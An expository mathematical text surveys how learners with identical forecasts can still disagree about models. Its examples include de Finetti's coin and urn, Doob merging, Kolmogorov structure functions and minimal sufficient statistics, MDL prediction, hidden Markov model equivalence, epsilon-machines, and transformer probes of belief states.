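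### A coin and an urn

A screen shows a series of successes and failures. One learner thinks each result is a flip of a coin of unknown bias, and initially considers all biases from 0 to 1 equally likely. The other thinks each result is a draw from an urn that started with one red and one black ball. Red counts as a success, and each drawn ball goes back into the urn with another of the same colour.

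After h successes in n draws, the urn contains h + 1 red balls out of n + 2, so the urn learner gives the next success a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). The coin learner's forecast is the average bias after updating,

∫p^(h+1)(1 − p)^(n−h) dp / ∫p^h(1 − p)^(n−h) dp = (h + 1)/(n + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. After 7 successes in 10, both learners give the next success a probability of 8/12.

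Since the two learners agree on the next result after every possible record, they also give every finite record the same probability. For success, success, failure, the urn learner multiplies 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 to get 1/12, and the coin learner gets 1/12 by averaging p²(1 − p) over all biases. The two models are observationally equivalent, and the distance between their forecasts is zero from the start. Both learners also expect the frequency of successes to settle at some value, with all values equally likely. But the coin learner thinks the coin's bias fixed this value before the first flip, while the urn learner thinks the early draws produce it.

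The difference matters if someone forces a result. Suppose that after the 7 successes in 10, someone places the coin by hand or picks the ball by colour, and everything else proceeds as usual. The urn gains a ball of the chosen colour, but the coin's bias stays the same, and a hand-placed coin gives no evidence about it. The learners then give these probabilities for a success on the twelfth result:

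| Eleventh result | Coin learner | Urn learner |
|---|---|---|
| Success, by chance | 9/13 | 9/13 |
| Success, forced | 8/12 | 9/13 |
| Failure, by chance | 8/13 | 8/13 |
| Failure, forced | 8/12 | 8/13 |

After 100 forced failures, the coin learner still gives the next success a probability of 8/12, but the urn learner gives it only 8/112, or about 0.07. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe the same contrast in *Do Finetti*. In a model where hidden parameters are fixed in advance, as the coin's bias is, forcing a value at one position leaves the forecasts for other positions unchanged. In their two-compartment urn, a forced draw changes later draws because the usual replacement still follows it. The section on causal graphs treats such interventions formally.

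A theorem by Bruno de Finetti explains why the two models match. A sequence is exchangeable if the probability of any finite record stays the same when its results are reordered. The urn's draws depend on one another, but they are exchangeable because a record's probability depends only on how many successes and failures it contains. De Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence of successes and failures has the same probabilities as repeated tosses of a coin whose bias was chosen at random. For this urn, the distribution of the bias is uniform.

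The sequence has to be infinite. Suppose an urn contains one red and one black ball, and someone draws both without replacement. The two possible orders are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable, but their colors never match. Two flips of a coin match with a probability of at least 1/2, whatever its bias, so no mixture of coins can produce the same distribution as this urn.

De Finetti concluded that only the forecasts matter. On this view, the unknown bias is a convenient way to write down exchangeable probabilities, and there is no further fact about it. Vovk quotes the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who described de Finetti as treating probabilities as "ultimate forms of judgment" that need no deeper knowledge beneath them. De Finetti also interpreted a probability as the price of a ticket that pays out if an event occurs. If the learners see only the screen and nobody interferes,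 nobody could tell from any record which of them should be paid for a ticket on the coin or the urn.

Forced results are a difficulty for this view, because a ticket on the result after a forced one can pay out, and the two learners would price it differently. A defender of de Finetti can reply that whether someone forced a result is itself observable, so the learners never had the same predictive distribution, because they gave different probabilities to records that include forced results. A success right after the 100 forced failures would then be evidence favouring the coin over the urn by about 9 to 1. This reply keeps the principle that only forecasts matter, but the forecasts must then cover what would follow interventions, which a learner who only watches cannot test.

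### A parameter that data never settle

The coin and urn learners use different mechanisms, but two learners can also share a mechanism and disagree forever about its parameters. Suppose a seed is viable with probability a, a viable seed gets enough water with probability b, and a seed sprouts only if both conditions hold. The learners see only whether each seed sprouts, which happens with probability ab.

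The first learner starts with independent uniform priors on a and b. The second has the same prior on b, but its prior on a has density 5a⁴, which favours high values. Their initial forecasts of a sprout are 1/4 and 5/12. Neither learner rules out any range of values of ab between 0 and 1, so their predictive distributions are absolutely continuous with respect to each other, and their forecasts merge.

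Suppose that after enough seeds both learners know that ab = 0.3. Then a must lie between 0.3 and 1, and b is 0.3/a. To find the density of a, replace the variables a and b by a and c = ab. Since b = c/a, a small change in c corresponds to a change 1/a times as large in b, so the density of a given c is proportional to its prior density times 1/a. For the first learner this is 1/a, and the mean of a is

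∫1 da / ∫(1/a) da = 0.7 / ln(1/0.3) = 0.7/1.204 ≈ 0.58,

where the integrals run from 0.3 to 1. For the second learner the density is proportional to 5a⁴ × 1/a, or simply a³, and the mean is

∫a⁴ da / ∫a³ da = [(1 − 0.3⁵)/5] / [(1 − 0.3⁴)/4] = 0.1995/0.2480 ≈ 0.80.

The data have given the learners some information about a. Its mean started at 0.50 for the first learner and 0.83 for the second, a gap of 0.33 that has since narrowed to 0.22. The gap will not narrow further, because all pairs with ab = 0.3 make the same forecasts and so keep their relative weights, as programs with identical forecasts do.

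If a gardener began to water every seed, b would become 1 and the probability of a sprout would become a. The first learner would forecast 0.58 and the second 0.80, although they had agreed on 0.3 until then. Both would then learn the value of a from the fraction of seeds that sprouted.

### When opinions about parameters merge

Joseph Doob's 1949 theorem gives a condition under which learners do agree about parameters. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, states it for observations that are independent given the parameter. If the parameter is identifiable, meaning that different values always produce different distributions of observations, a Bayesian learner's beliefs concentrate around the true value, except possibly when that value lies in a set to which the learner's prior gave probability zero. Two learners whose beliefs both concentrate this way agree in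 the limit.

The seeds fail this condition because a = 0.5, b = 0.6 and a = 0.6, b = 0.5 give the same forecasts. The product ab is identifiable, and both learners find it. A coin's bias is also identifiable, but that doesn't establish whether the coin or the urn is the right explanation. Doob's theorem concerns learners who already share a family of models and differ only in their priors over its parameters.

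The exception for values with prior probability zero can be large. In Liang's example, a learner who starts out certain that a parameter is 0 never learns any other value. The theorem still holds, because the prior gave all other values probability zero. In models with infinitely many parameters, the exceptions can be less obvious. QuantEcon cites a 1986 result by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman in which a learner estimates the centre of a distribution whose shape is also unknown. The learner's beliefs can fail to concentrate on the truth even though the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of it.

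Diaconis and Freedman also defined another form of weak merging, in which two learners merge if their expected values for every bounded continuous function of the parameter converge. Beliefs concentrated tightly around 0.6500 and 0.6501 count as close, even if they do not overlap and so have a total variation distance of 1. Petrone, Rousseau and Scricciolo (2012), in *Bayes and empirical Bayes*, report the main result: a learner merges in this way with Bayesians of every other prior if and only if the learner's beliefs would concentrate on the true parameter whatever its value. This form can apply even when each learner rules out what the other believes, but it too requires different parameters to produce different distributions.

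A small doubt about the model can destroy identifiability. Suppose that either A or B is true, and that a test is known to report the correct answer 80 per cent of the time. Each report of A multiplies the odds in favour of A by 4, and each report of B divides them by 4. If 80 of 100 reports are for A, the odds grow by a factor of 4⁶⁰, enough to overwhelm almost any prior.

Liang presents a result by Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz in which the learners are slightly unsure how accurate the reports are. For example, suppose the first learner spreads 99 per cent of the prior probability evenly over a range of width 0.05 around 0.8, and the second does the same around 0.7. Both spread the remaining 1 per cent evenly over all accuracies from 0 to 1 and give A and B equal odds. If 80 per cent of reports are for A in the long run, either A is true and the accuracy is 0.8,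 or B is true and the accuracy is 0.2.

The first learner's prior density is 19.81 at 0.8 and 0.01 at 0.2, so this learner ends up favouring A by 1,981 to 1. The second learner's density is 0.01 at both values, so the odds remain even. Both learners expect 80 per cent of future reports to be for A, but more reports will not bring them closer on whether A is true. They would agree if both were certain from the start that the test is right more than half the time, because a long-run frequency of 0.8 would then rule out B.

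## One data string with several best two-part models

A Bayesian learner can keep many hypotheses, but a learner who wants a single explanation has to choose one. A common rule is to choose the model that gives the shortest two-part code, where the first part states the model and the second identifies the data among the strings the model allows. Even for one string on one machine, several models can tie for the shortest code, and the tied models may have nothing in common.

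### Separating pattern from noise

In 1974 Kolmogorov proposed that a model of a string x could be a finite set A of strings that includes x. Stating the set takes K(A) bits, and picking out x by its position in the set takes log₂|A| bits, where |A| is the number of members. The two parts together describe x, so apart from a small error their total is at least K(x), the length of the shortest program for x. *Algorithmic Statistics* (Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, 2001) calls the set an algorithmic sufficient statistic if the total is about K(x).

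Suppose x consists of 1,000 coin flips followed by 1,000 zeros, so that K(x) is about 1,000 bits. The set of all 2,000-bit strings takes very few bits to state, but picking out x from it takes 2,000 bits, because the model doesn't include the fact that the second half is all zeros. The set of 2,000-bit strings that end in 1,000 zeros is almost as easy to state, and picking out x from it takes only 1,000 bits. The two parts total about K(x), so this set is sufficient. The set that contains only x is also sufficient, with about 1,000 bits in the first part and none in the second, but its first part describes the coin flips as well as the pattern. The minimal sufficient statistic is the sufficient statistic that takes the fewest bits to state, which here is the set of strings that end in 1,000 zeros.

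Vereshchagin (2010), in *Algorithmic Minimal Sufficient Statistics*, gives an equivalent test with two conditions. A short program must compute A from x, so that the model contains only information already in x. And given A, no description of x may be much shorter than x's position in A, so that the model misses no pattern in x. Neither condition makes the model unique, and Gács, Tromp and Vitányi warn that even a minimal sufficient statistic may not be the only one.

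Using sets as models loses little generality. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, show how to replace any probability distribution over finitely many strings with a set that, for an n-bit string, does worse by at most a constant times log₂ n bits. Most of the results below hold only up to an error of this kind. For a million-bit string the logarithm is about 20, but the constant is unspecified.

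### The trade-off between complexity and size

A learner can also limit the model's complexity and look for the smallest set within that limit. For each limit of i bits, the structure function of x gives log₂|A|, where A is the smallest set that contains x and takes at most i bits to state. For an n-bit string of complexity k, the curve starts near n, because the set of all n-bit strings is very simple. It reaches zero at about i = k, where the limit is high enough to allow the set containing only x. The sum of i and the curve's height can never be much less than k, because the two-part code would then be shorter than the shortest program for x. Sufficient statistics lie on the line where this sum equals k, and the minimal one lies where the curve first meets that line.

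The curve falls by at least about one bit for each extra bit of model complexity. A learner can list the members of a set containing x in order, cut the list into 2^s equal parts and keep the part that contains x. Naming the part takes s bits, and picking out x within it takes s fewer bits than before, so the total code length stays the same. The learner can always move bits from the second part of the code to the first this way, but may be unable to move them back.

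Within these constraints, Vereshchagin and Vitányi (2004) prove in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* that strings exist with curves of every shape, although complicated shapes increase the error. At one extreme, a very simple model is sufficient, as for the coin flips followed by zeros. At the other, the two-part total stays near n until the model is as complex as x itself. Such a string is called antistochastic, and its only sufficient statistics are models that specify it almost completely.

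### Two models that share nothing

For a string x of 1,000 coin flips, with K(x) close to 1,000, many models tie:

| Model | Bits to state the model | Bits to pick out x | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000-bit strings | about 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All strings with the same left half as x | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| All strings with the same right half as x | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| All strings with the same even-numbered bits as x | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
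| Only x | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Vereshchagin and Shen use the left half and the right half to show that models with the same scores can contain different information. The two halves are independent, so a program that computes one half from the other takes about 500 bits, as many as one with no input, and so the two models share no structure by the translation standard.

The two learners who choose these models agree on how complex the string is and how well each model fits it, but they forecast different data. If the source ran again, one would expect the same left half with a new right half, and the other would expect a new left half with the same right half. Because x is the only string possible under both models, the total variation distance between the forecasts is almost 1. This disagreement does not appear while x is the only record.

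Choosing the minimal sufficient statistic breaks this tie in favour of the set of all 1,000-bit strings, a model in which the whole record is noise. The tie remains for learners that require a model of about 500 bits, because the curve there falls by exactly one bit for each extra bit of model complexity, and a learner can choose freely which bits to move into the model.

### When the best models agree

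Vereshchagin and Shen show that if the curve falls steeply just before a model's complexity, all the best models of that complexity carry the same information, in the sense that short programs can compute each from the others. They show this by comparing every model with a standard one, which comes from a list of strings.

The list for a limit m comes from running all programs of up to m bits in parallel and adding each new string when a program prints it and halts. The list eventually contains every string of complexity at most m, but no general procedure can determine when it is complete. Its final length, written Ω_m, is a kind of halting number, because anyone who knows it can stop waiting for more programs to halt once the list reaches that length.

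Suppose the list has 13 strings, an unrealistically small number. In binary, 13 is 1101, or 8 + 4 + 1, so we divide the list into blocks of the first 8 strings, the next 4 and the last one. The standard model of a string is the block that contains it, so the tenth string's model is the block of strings 9 to 12. A computer can find this block from only the limit m and the first two binary digits of 13. Those digits show that at least 12 strings will appear, so the computer can wait for the twelfth and keep the last four.

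Describing a block of 2^j strings takes about m − j bits, and picking out one member takes another j bits, for a total of about m. If m equals the complexity of x, the block that contains x is therefore a sufficient statistic.

A short program can also compute a standard model from any other model A. Given A, it sets a suitable limit m, runs the programs until every member of A has appeared on the list, and uses the position of the last member to find the block that contains x. This block is a standard model that is at least as good as A and no more complex.

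If the curve falls steeply just before A's complexity, every much simpler model does worse, so the block must be about as complex as A. If two objects are equally complex and a short program computes one from the other, another short program does the reverse. The block and A therefore contain the same information, as does every other model with the same complexity and size. The argument fails for the halves of the random string because the standard model there can be much simpler than either half.

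Vereshchagin and Shen also report that a short program computes a minimal sufficient statistic from any other sufficient statistic. So a learner who has removed some of the noise from x can remove the rest without going back to x.

### Why unrelated data can have the same best model

The same construction shows that a standard model of complexity i contains the same information as Ω_i, the halting number for programs of up to i bits, a result that Vereshchagin and Shen say "looks like a failure". The computer used the first i digits of Ω_m to find the block. A computer given the block can run the programs until all of the block's members appear, then recover those digits by counting the strings listed so far. The first i digits of Ω_m are equivalent to Ω_i, whatever the value of m.

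The best model of x therefore contains information about which short programs halt, and x affects the model's content only through the model's complexity. Vereshchagin concludes that if two strings, even unrelated ones, have minimal models of about the same complexity, short programs compute each model from the other. Vereshchagin and Shen give the example of someone who digitises an old recording and hopes that the minimal sufficient statistic will separate the original sound from the scratches. But two different recordings could yield the same "restored" information.

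Data with complex minimal models are very unusual. Vereshchagin and Shen consider n-bit strings whose good models all take more than α bits to state. They prove that a random program prints one of these strings with probability at most 2^−α times a fixed power of n. Each such string contains about α bits of information about the halting number, and a random process is very unlikely to produce much information about any particular string.

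The problem is different for ordinary data, because if a short random program could have produced the recording, its minimal model is almost certainly very simple. The second part of the code then contains the melody's unpredictable details as well as the scratches, since the theory separates the two parts only by compressibility, regardless of what matters to a listener.

The equivalence with halting numbers also depends on how much error the definitions allow. Bauwens (2009), in *On the equivalence between minimal sufficient statistics, minimal typical models…*, requires the two-part total to match K(x) within a constant instead of a logarithmic error. For some strings, the minimal statistic then also contains a lot of information unrelated to halting, up to a fixed fraction of the string's length. But Bauwens describes this extra information as noise, and a slightly looser definition removes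 it, so the stricter definition does not recover the original sound either.

### Two minimal models with different internal structure

Two minimal models can differ in structure even when short programs translate between them. Vereshchagin constructs an example for any size k.

A 2,000-bit string is simple, in the sense used here, if it belongs to a set that has at most 2^1,000 members and can be described in fewer than 1,000 bits. There are fewer than 2^1,000 such sets, so together they cannot contain every 2,000-bit string. Let y be the first string, in alphabetical order, that they leave out. Its complexity is about 1,000, because the number of programs shorter than 1,000 bits that halt can be written in 1,000 bits, and a computer given that number can list all the simple strings and find y. Let x be y followed by 1,000 coin flips, which gives x a complexity of about 2,000.

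One model, A, contains all 3,000-bit strings that begin with y. The other, B, contains the same strings plus every 3,000-bit string of complexity below 1,000. There are fewer than 2^1,000 extra strings, so B is less than twice as large as A. Each model takes about 1,000 bits to describe, and picking out x from it takes about 1,000 more. Both are minimal sufficient statistics.

We can compare the structures of A and B by treating each model as data and asking which families of sets contain it. A belongs to a family of 2^1,500 sets that takes about 500 bits to state. Each set in the family contains the strings with one particular 2,000-bit opening, and the first 500 bits of every opening match those of y. But any family of that size that contains B takes about 1,000 bits to state.

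To prove this, suppose a family contains B, and drop any sets in it that are much larger than B. The remaining sets are too few and too small to cover all 3,000-bit strings. The first string they leave out is not in B, so its complexity is at least 1,000. Since a short program computes this string from the family, the family's complexity must also be about 1,000.

A cleaned-up version of x should have the structure that remains once the coin flips are gone. A has this structure because it is equivalent to y, but B lacks it. Vereshchagin concludes that a model can be a minimal sufficient statistic without being a good account of the data.

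### Strong models

Vereshchagin's remedy restricts the programs that may translate between data and models. A total program halts with an output on every input. A model is strong if a short total program computes it from x. The model A is strong because a short total program can read the first 2,000 bits of any string and describe the set of strings that share them.

If short total programs translate between two objects in both directions, the objects have almost the same structure function. Since A and B do not, at least one direction lacks such a program. One does exist from B to A, because y is the only 2,000-bit opening that B combines with every possible ending. A program can search any finite set for such an opening and print an empty set if it finds none. Any short program that computes B from A must therefore run forever on some other inputs. Doubrovinski's distance between programs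 similarly allows only translators that work on every program.

Vereshchagin and Shen give another way to recognise strong models. Up to small changes, they are the classes of simple partitions, where a short rule sorts strings into classes that do not overlap. Sorting strings by their first 2,000 bits is such a rule. The blocks of the halting list do not overlap either, but the rule that defines them all takes about m bits to state because it reveals Ω_m. Vereshchagin and Shen also report Alexey Milovanov's proof that some strings have a good strong model but no strong standard model of similar complexity and size.

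With this restriction, the best model is unique in a stricter sense. Vereshchagin proves that if A and B are minimal sufficient statistics of x and A is strong, a short total program computes A from B. If both are strong, short total programs compute each from the other, so the models also have almost the same structure.

The proof starts from the total program p that computes A from x. This program must output A on many members of B, because otherwise x would have a shorter description as one of the few members that produce A. Since p gives only one output for each member, only a few sets can be the output for that many members. A total program can therefore list these sets and use a few extra bits to identify A.

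Some strings, which Vereshchagin and Shen call strange, have no strong model near the minimal one. Ignoring logarithmic errors, one of their theorems gives a 3,000-bit string of complexity 2,000 with a sufficient statistic that takes 1,000 bits to state and has 2^1,000 members. Even with total programs of up to 1,000 bits, every strong sufficient model is about as complex as the string itself. The uniqueness theorem does not apply to this string because none of its minimal sufficient statistics is strong.

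The true source of the data can fail the test. For some sets, more than 99 per cent of the members are strange, and the set is not a strong model of those members. A learner who received a random member and accepted only strong models would almost always reject the set that member came from. But these sets are complex, and a short random program would almost never produce such strings.

When no minimal model is strong, a learner could choose the simplest strong one. Vereshchagin and Shen leave open whether that choice is unique. They also ask whether two strong sufficient statistics that overlap little always have a common simplification. For example, given a random 1,000-bit string, a model that fixes bits 1 to 500 and a model that fixes bits 251 to 750 can both be simplified to the model that fixes only bits 251 to 500.

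### A small change of machine can move the minimal model

Two learners on different machines may also choose different minimal models. By the invariance theorem, changing the machine shifts all complexities, and therefore the structure function, by at most a constant. But a model counts as sufficient if its two-part total exceeds K(x) by no more than a tolerance the learner chooses, and for some strings the minimal model depends heavily on that tolerance.

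Vereshchagin proves that for suitable k and α there is a string of 2k bits, with complexity about k, whose curve leaves the sufficiency line very gradually. Leaving out logarithmic errors, the simplest model with 2^j members has complexity k − jk/(k + α), for j up to k + α. Adding j gives the two-part total, which exceeds k by jα/(k + α). If the tolerance is ε bits, j can be as large as ε(k + α)/α, and the complexity of the minimal model is

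k − ε(k/α).

Each extra bit of tolerance therefore lowers the minimal model's complexity by k/α bits, which is 1,000 bits when k = 1,000,000 and α = 1,000.

The theorem concerns a single machine, but it has a consequence for learners on different machines. Suppose switching machines lowers K(x) by 100 bits and leaves the models' complexities unchanged. Every model's total then exceeds K(x) by 100 bits more than before, which has the same effect as lowering the tolerance by 100 bits. The minimal model would become about 100,000 bits more complex.

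Logarithmic errors make this figure uncertain. Vereshchagin's formula adds an error of order log n to ε before multiplying by k/α. For a string of two million bits, log₂ n is about 21, so the error is about 21,000 bits of model complexity if the unspecified constant is 1, and as large as the effect if the constant is 5. The conclusion is safer when the shift is larger. With emulators of 300 and 500 bits, the excess of a model's total over K(x) could change by up to 800 bits, which could move the minimal model by up to 800,000 bits.

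Sophistication, a related measure, has the same weakness. *Meaningful Information* explains that a string's sophistication is the complexity of its minimal sufficient statistic when the models are total programs. *m-sophistication* (2010) notes that sophistication is unstable when the tolerance changes, and that researchers defined a coarser version for this reason.

Changing the machine is less likely to change which model is minimal when the curve leaves the sufficiency line abruptly. If every simpler model has a total description length far above K(x), a modest shift in lengths cannot make any of them acceptable. The tolerance must also be larger than the shift, or the change of machine could rule out the minimal model.

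### Forecasting with the shortest description

A learner who only wants forecasts can use the shortest two-part code without settling on a final model. Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, considers a learner with a countable list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a probability distribution Q over infinite sequences, with a code length K(Q). After seeing x, the learner selects the hypothesis that minimises

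K(Q) − log₂ Q(x)

and uses it alone to forecast the rest of the sequence. This is the same two-part criterion as before, because if Q gives equal probability to every member of a set A, then −log₂ Q(x) equals log₂|A|.

Hutter proves that if the true source is on the list, the selected hypothesis's forecasts for the entire future converge to the true ones in total variation, with probability 1. Two learners with different code lengths can therefore come to agree on forecasts, as long as both lists contain the source. The theorem does not require the hypotheses to be identifiable.

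The learner may never settle on one hypothesis. In one of Hutter's examples, the true source is a coin with a fixed bias, and a rival hypothesis has a bias that approaches the true one while moving above and below it. For a suitable rival, the evidence for one hypothesis over the other converges to the difference between their code lengths while oscillating around it. The learner then switches between a fixed and a changing bias forever, even though the two forecasts become indistinguishable.

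Hutter shows that the learner's task cannot in general be reduced to identifying a fixed group of hypotheses whose forecasts eventually agree, because whether two hypotheses come to agree can depend on the data. For example, two hypotheses might make the same forecasts if the first observation is 1, but forecast flips of differently biased coins if it is 0.

When the hypotheses are deterministic, the learner keeps the simplest one until it makes a wrong forecast. On strictly alternating bits, the opposite rule and the copy rule are both always right, so each learner keeps whichever rule is shorter in its own language.

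Relying on one hypothesis at a time can make learning much slower. If the true hypothesis is the thousandth on the list, the learner can make up to 999 wrong forecasts as it eliminates the simpler ones. A Bayesian who follows the weighted majority, with weights proportional to 1/i² for the i-th hypothesis, makes only about 20. Poland and Hutter (2004), in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, find a similar gap for probabilistic hypotheses, where the error bound for the two-part method is exponentially larger than that for a Bayesian mixture. They also compare several ways of forecasting with two-part codes, and the forecasts from one of them converge only if the learner eventually stops changing its model.

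## Two hidden-state models of one random process

Even learners who know the exact probability of every sequence can explain the sequences with different hidden states. A hidden Markov model has a set of states. At each step it emits a symbol and moves to a state, possibly the same one, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the symbols but not the states, so the state is a latent variable.

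For each symbol x, let T(x) be the table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the machine in state i emits x and moves to state j. If the row vector π lists the starting probabilities of the states, the probability of a sequence is

π · T(x₁) · T(x₂) ⋯ T(xₜ) · **1**,

where **1** is a column of ones. Two models generate the same process if they give every finite sequence the same probability. Faigle and Schönhuth (2008), in *Efficient Tests for Equivalence of Hidden Markov Processes and Quantum Random Walks*, give a trivial example. A machine with one state that always emits "a" is equivalent to a machine with two states that both always emit "a".

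Harder cases need a test of whether two hidden-state models produce the same random process. David Blackwell and Lambert Koopmans raised this problem in 1957, and Ito, Amari and Kobayashi solved it fully in 1992. The running time of their method grows exponentially with the number of hidden states, while a method by Faigle and Schönhuth has a running time that grows only as the fourth power of that number.

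Because the formula is linear, a finite test can show whether two models agree on every sequence. If the models have m and n states, multiplying out everything in the formula except the final column of ones gives m numbers for one model and n for the other, which can be written side by side as a single row for each sequence. The models agree on a sequence if the first m numbers in its row have the same sum as the other n. If they agree on several sequences, they also agree on any sequence whose row is a weighted sum of those rows. At most m + n rows can be independent, and once increasing the length by one adds no new independent row, no further increase will. It is therefore enough to check sequences of length m + n − 1. For two models with two states each, these are the eight binary sequences of length 3.

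### Two states or infinitely many

Marzen and Crutchfield (2014), in *Informational and Causal Architecture of Discrete-Time Renewal Processes*, analyse the simple nonunifilar source, a machine with two states, A and B. In state A it always emits 0, then stays in A or moves to B. In state B it either emits 0 and stays or emits 1 and moves to A. Here, each choice has probability 1/2.

A learner who knows the machine can forecast by working out how likely each state is. Right after a 1, the machine is in A. The probability that it then emits n zeros without leaving A is 2^−n. The probability that it moves to B on one particular zero and stays there is also 2^−n, and it could have moved on any of the n zeros. The odds of B against A are therefore n to 1, so B has probability n/(n + 1). Only B can emit a 1, and it does so half the time, so the forecast of a 1 is n/(2(n + 1)).

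Another learner has never heard of A and B and only counts the zeros since the last 1. From a long record, this learner finds that a gap of exactly n zeros has probability n/2^(n+1), and a gap of at least n zeros has probability (n + 1)/2^n. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the chance that the gap ends now. The two methods give the same forecasts:

| Zeros since the last 1 | Probability of state B | Forecast of a 1 from the states | Probability of a gap of exactly this length | Probability of a gap of at least this length | Forecast of a 1 from the gaps |
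|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 3/16 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 2/5 | 1/8 | 5/16 | 2/5 |

The forecast keeps rising towards 1/2 but never reaches it, so every count gives a different forecast. A predictor whose state follows from the data therefore needs infinitely many states, one for each count, even though a two-state machine generates the process.

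The learners can translate part of each other's models. The count and the probability that the machine is in B determine each other, but the count does not determine which state the machine is in. Even with the complete record, they could not tell when it moved. If five zeros separate two 1s, the move was equally likely to have happened at any of the five.

The models also give different predictions for interventions. Suppose that after two zeros someone covers the next symbol and displays a 1 instead. If the displayed count drives the process, the following symbol must be 0. If the hidden machine drives it, the false 1 has no effect, and the following symbol is a 1 with probability 1/4.

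### Grouping pasts by their forecasts

In 1989 James Crutchfield and Karl Young proposed a way to build a model from the forecasts alone. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if each future sequence has the same probability after one as after the other. The causal states and the transitions between them form the process's epsilon-machine. For the simple nonunifilar source, all pasts that end in a 1 followed by three zeros form one causal state, and the epsilon-machine is the counting model.

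Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, prove that the causal-state model is the unique minimal model among those that predict as well as possible. If the past determines such a model's state, two pasts that lead to different forecasts can't share a state, because the model would get at least one forecast wrong. Each state is therefore a causal state or part of one, and the smallest model doesn't split any causal states. Unlike the minimal models of a single string in the previous section, this model is unique without any restriction on how learners translate.

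*Equivalence of History and Generator Epsilon-Machines* (Travers and Crutchfield, 2011) gives a version of the result for machines with finitely many states, each reachable from every other. In each machine, the current state and the next symbol must together determine the next state, a property called unifilarity, and no two of its states may give the same probabilities to all futures. Any two machines that meet these conditions and generate the same process are identical except for the names of their states.

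The proof shows that an observer who knows such a machine and watches it long enough becomes almost certain of its state. Each state therefore corresponds to a class of pasts that lead to the same forecasts. These classes depend only on the process, so they are the same for both machines.

Neither property alone is enough. A process in which 1s alternate with random bits has a unifilar machine with four states, but these form two pairs, and the states within each pair make identical forecasts, so merging each pair leaves two states. The machine with states A and B has distinct states but is not unifilar, because after a 0 from state A it could be in either state.

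The name "causal state" can mislead, because causal states are defined using only the probabilities of observables. A process has the same epsilon-machine whether a hidden machine or a counter produces the symbols, so the epsilon-machine does not determine what would follow a false 1 on the display.

### The cheapest generator is not the cheapest predictor

A generator only has to produce sequences with the right probabilities. Its state doesn't have to be recoverable from the past, which can save memory. One measure of memory is the entropy of the state, the average number of bits needed to record it. This equals −Σ πᵢ log₂ πᵢ, where πᵢ is the share of time the machine spends in state i. For the simple nonunifilar source, the two-state generator needs 1 bit and the counting model needs about 2.7 bits. The counting model has infinitely many states, but its memory is finite because long gaps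 are rare.

The two models can differ even when both have few states. Suppose each symbol in a binary sequence differs from the previous one with probability 0.45. The minimal predictor has to remember the last symbol, which takes a full bit because 0 and 1 are equally common. Remembering it raises the chance of guessing the next symbol correctly only from 0.50 to 0.55.

Wolfgang Löhr and Nihat Ay found a generator with three states that uses less memory. Nine times in ten, it enters a state that emits a fair coin flip, where it does not have to store the last symbol. Otherwise, it enters one of two states that repeat the last symbol. The probability of a repeat is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, as required. The generator is in the coin-flip state 90 per cent of the time and in each of the others 5 per cent, so the entropy of its state distribution is about 0.57 bits. It has more states than the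 predictor but uses less memory, so which model is smaller depends on whether one counts states or bits.

Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017), in *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*, found the true minimum for all binary processes in which the next symbol depends only on the last, which is about 0.44 bits in this example. The machine has an ordinary state that emits 0 with probability 0.55 and a special state that always emits 1. After a 0 it enters the ordinary state, and after a 1 it enters the special state with probability 2/11. It is in the special state only one-eleventh of the time.

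Swapping 0 and 1 changes this generator but leaves the process unchanged, so the swap gives a second generator of the same process, with the same entropy, whose special state always emits 0. Two learners who both look for the generator with the least memory could therefore choose different models, one in which the process occasionally forces a 1 and one in which it occasionally forces a 0. Ruebeck and colleagues report a similar tie when each symbol differs from the previous one with probability 3/4.

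Two learners with the same forecasts reach the same explanation if both want the minimal predictor. If both want the minimal generator, they may need a further rule to break ties. If one wants a predictor and the other a generator, they can disagree permanently, because no observation can show that either standard is better. Marzen and Crutchfield call the choice "a matter of taste and desired implementation", apart from concerns such as overfitting and ease of inference.

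According to *Ideal stochastic process modeling with post-quantum quasiprobabilistic theories* (2024), researchers have a general recipe for constructing the predictor, but they know minimal generators only for selected cases and have no systematic way to find the others. The predictor is also the right model for calculating how unpredictable a process is. A learner who wants to know how a physical system produces its output with little memory has more reason to look for a generator.

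### Belief states inside trained networks

Neural networks can show which hidden quantities a predictor forms when nobody specifies them. A belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer assigns to a model's hidden states after seeing the data so far. For the simple nonunifilar source, the belief state after two zeros is 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to predict the next symbol of small hidden Markov models. They then used linear regression to fit a probe from the networks' activations, the numbers a network computes internally, to the correct belief states. One of these models, Mess3, has three hidden states, and its belief states form a fractal pattern in a triangle. The probe recovered this pattern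 from a plane within the 64-dimensional activations of the last layer, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when the researchers fitted the probe on 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the probe mapped all the activations to the centre of the triangle.

In Mess3 the forecast for the next symbol determines the belief state, so the network might have represented only that forecast. A second source emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next symbol but not for later ones. No single layer represented these states well, but all the layers together did. Distances between representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of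 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol forecasts.

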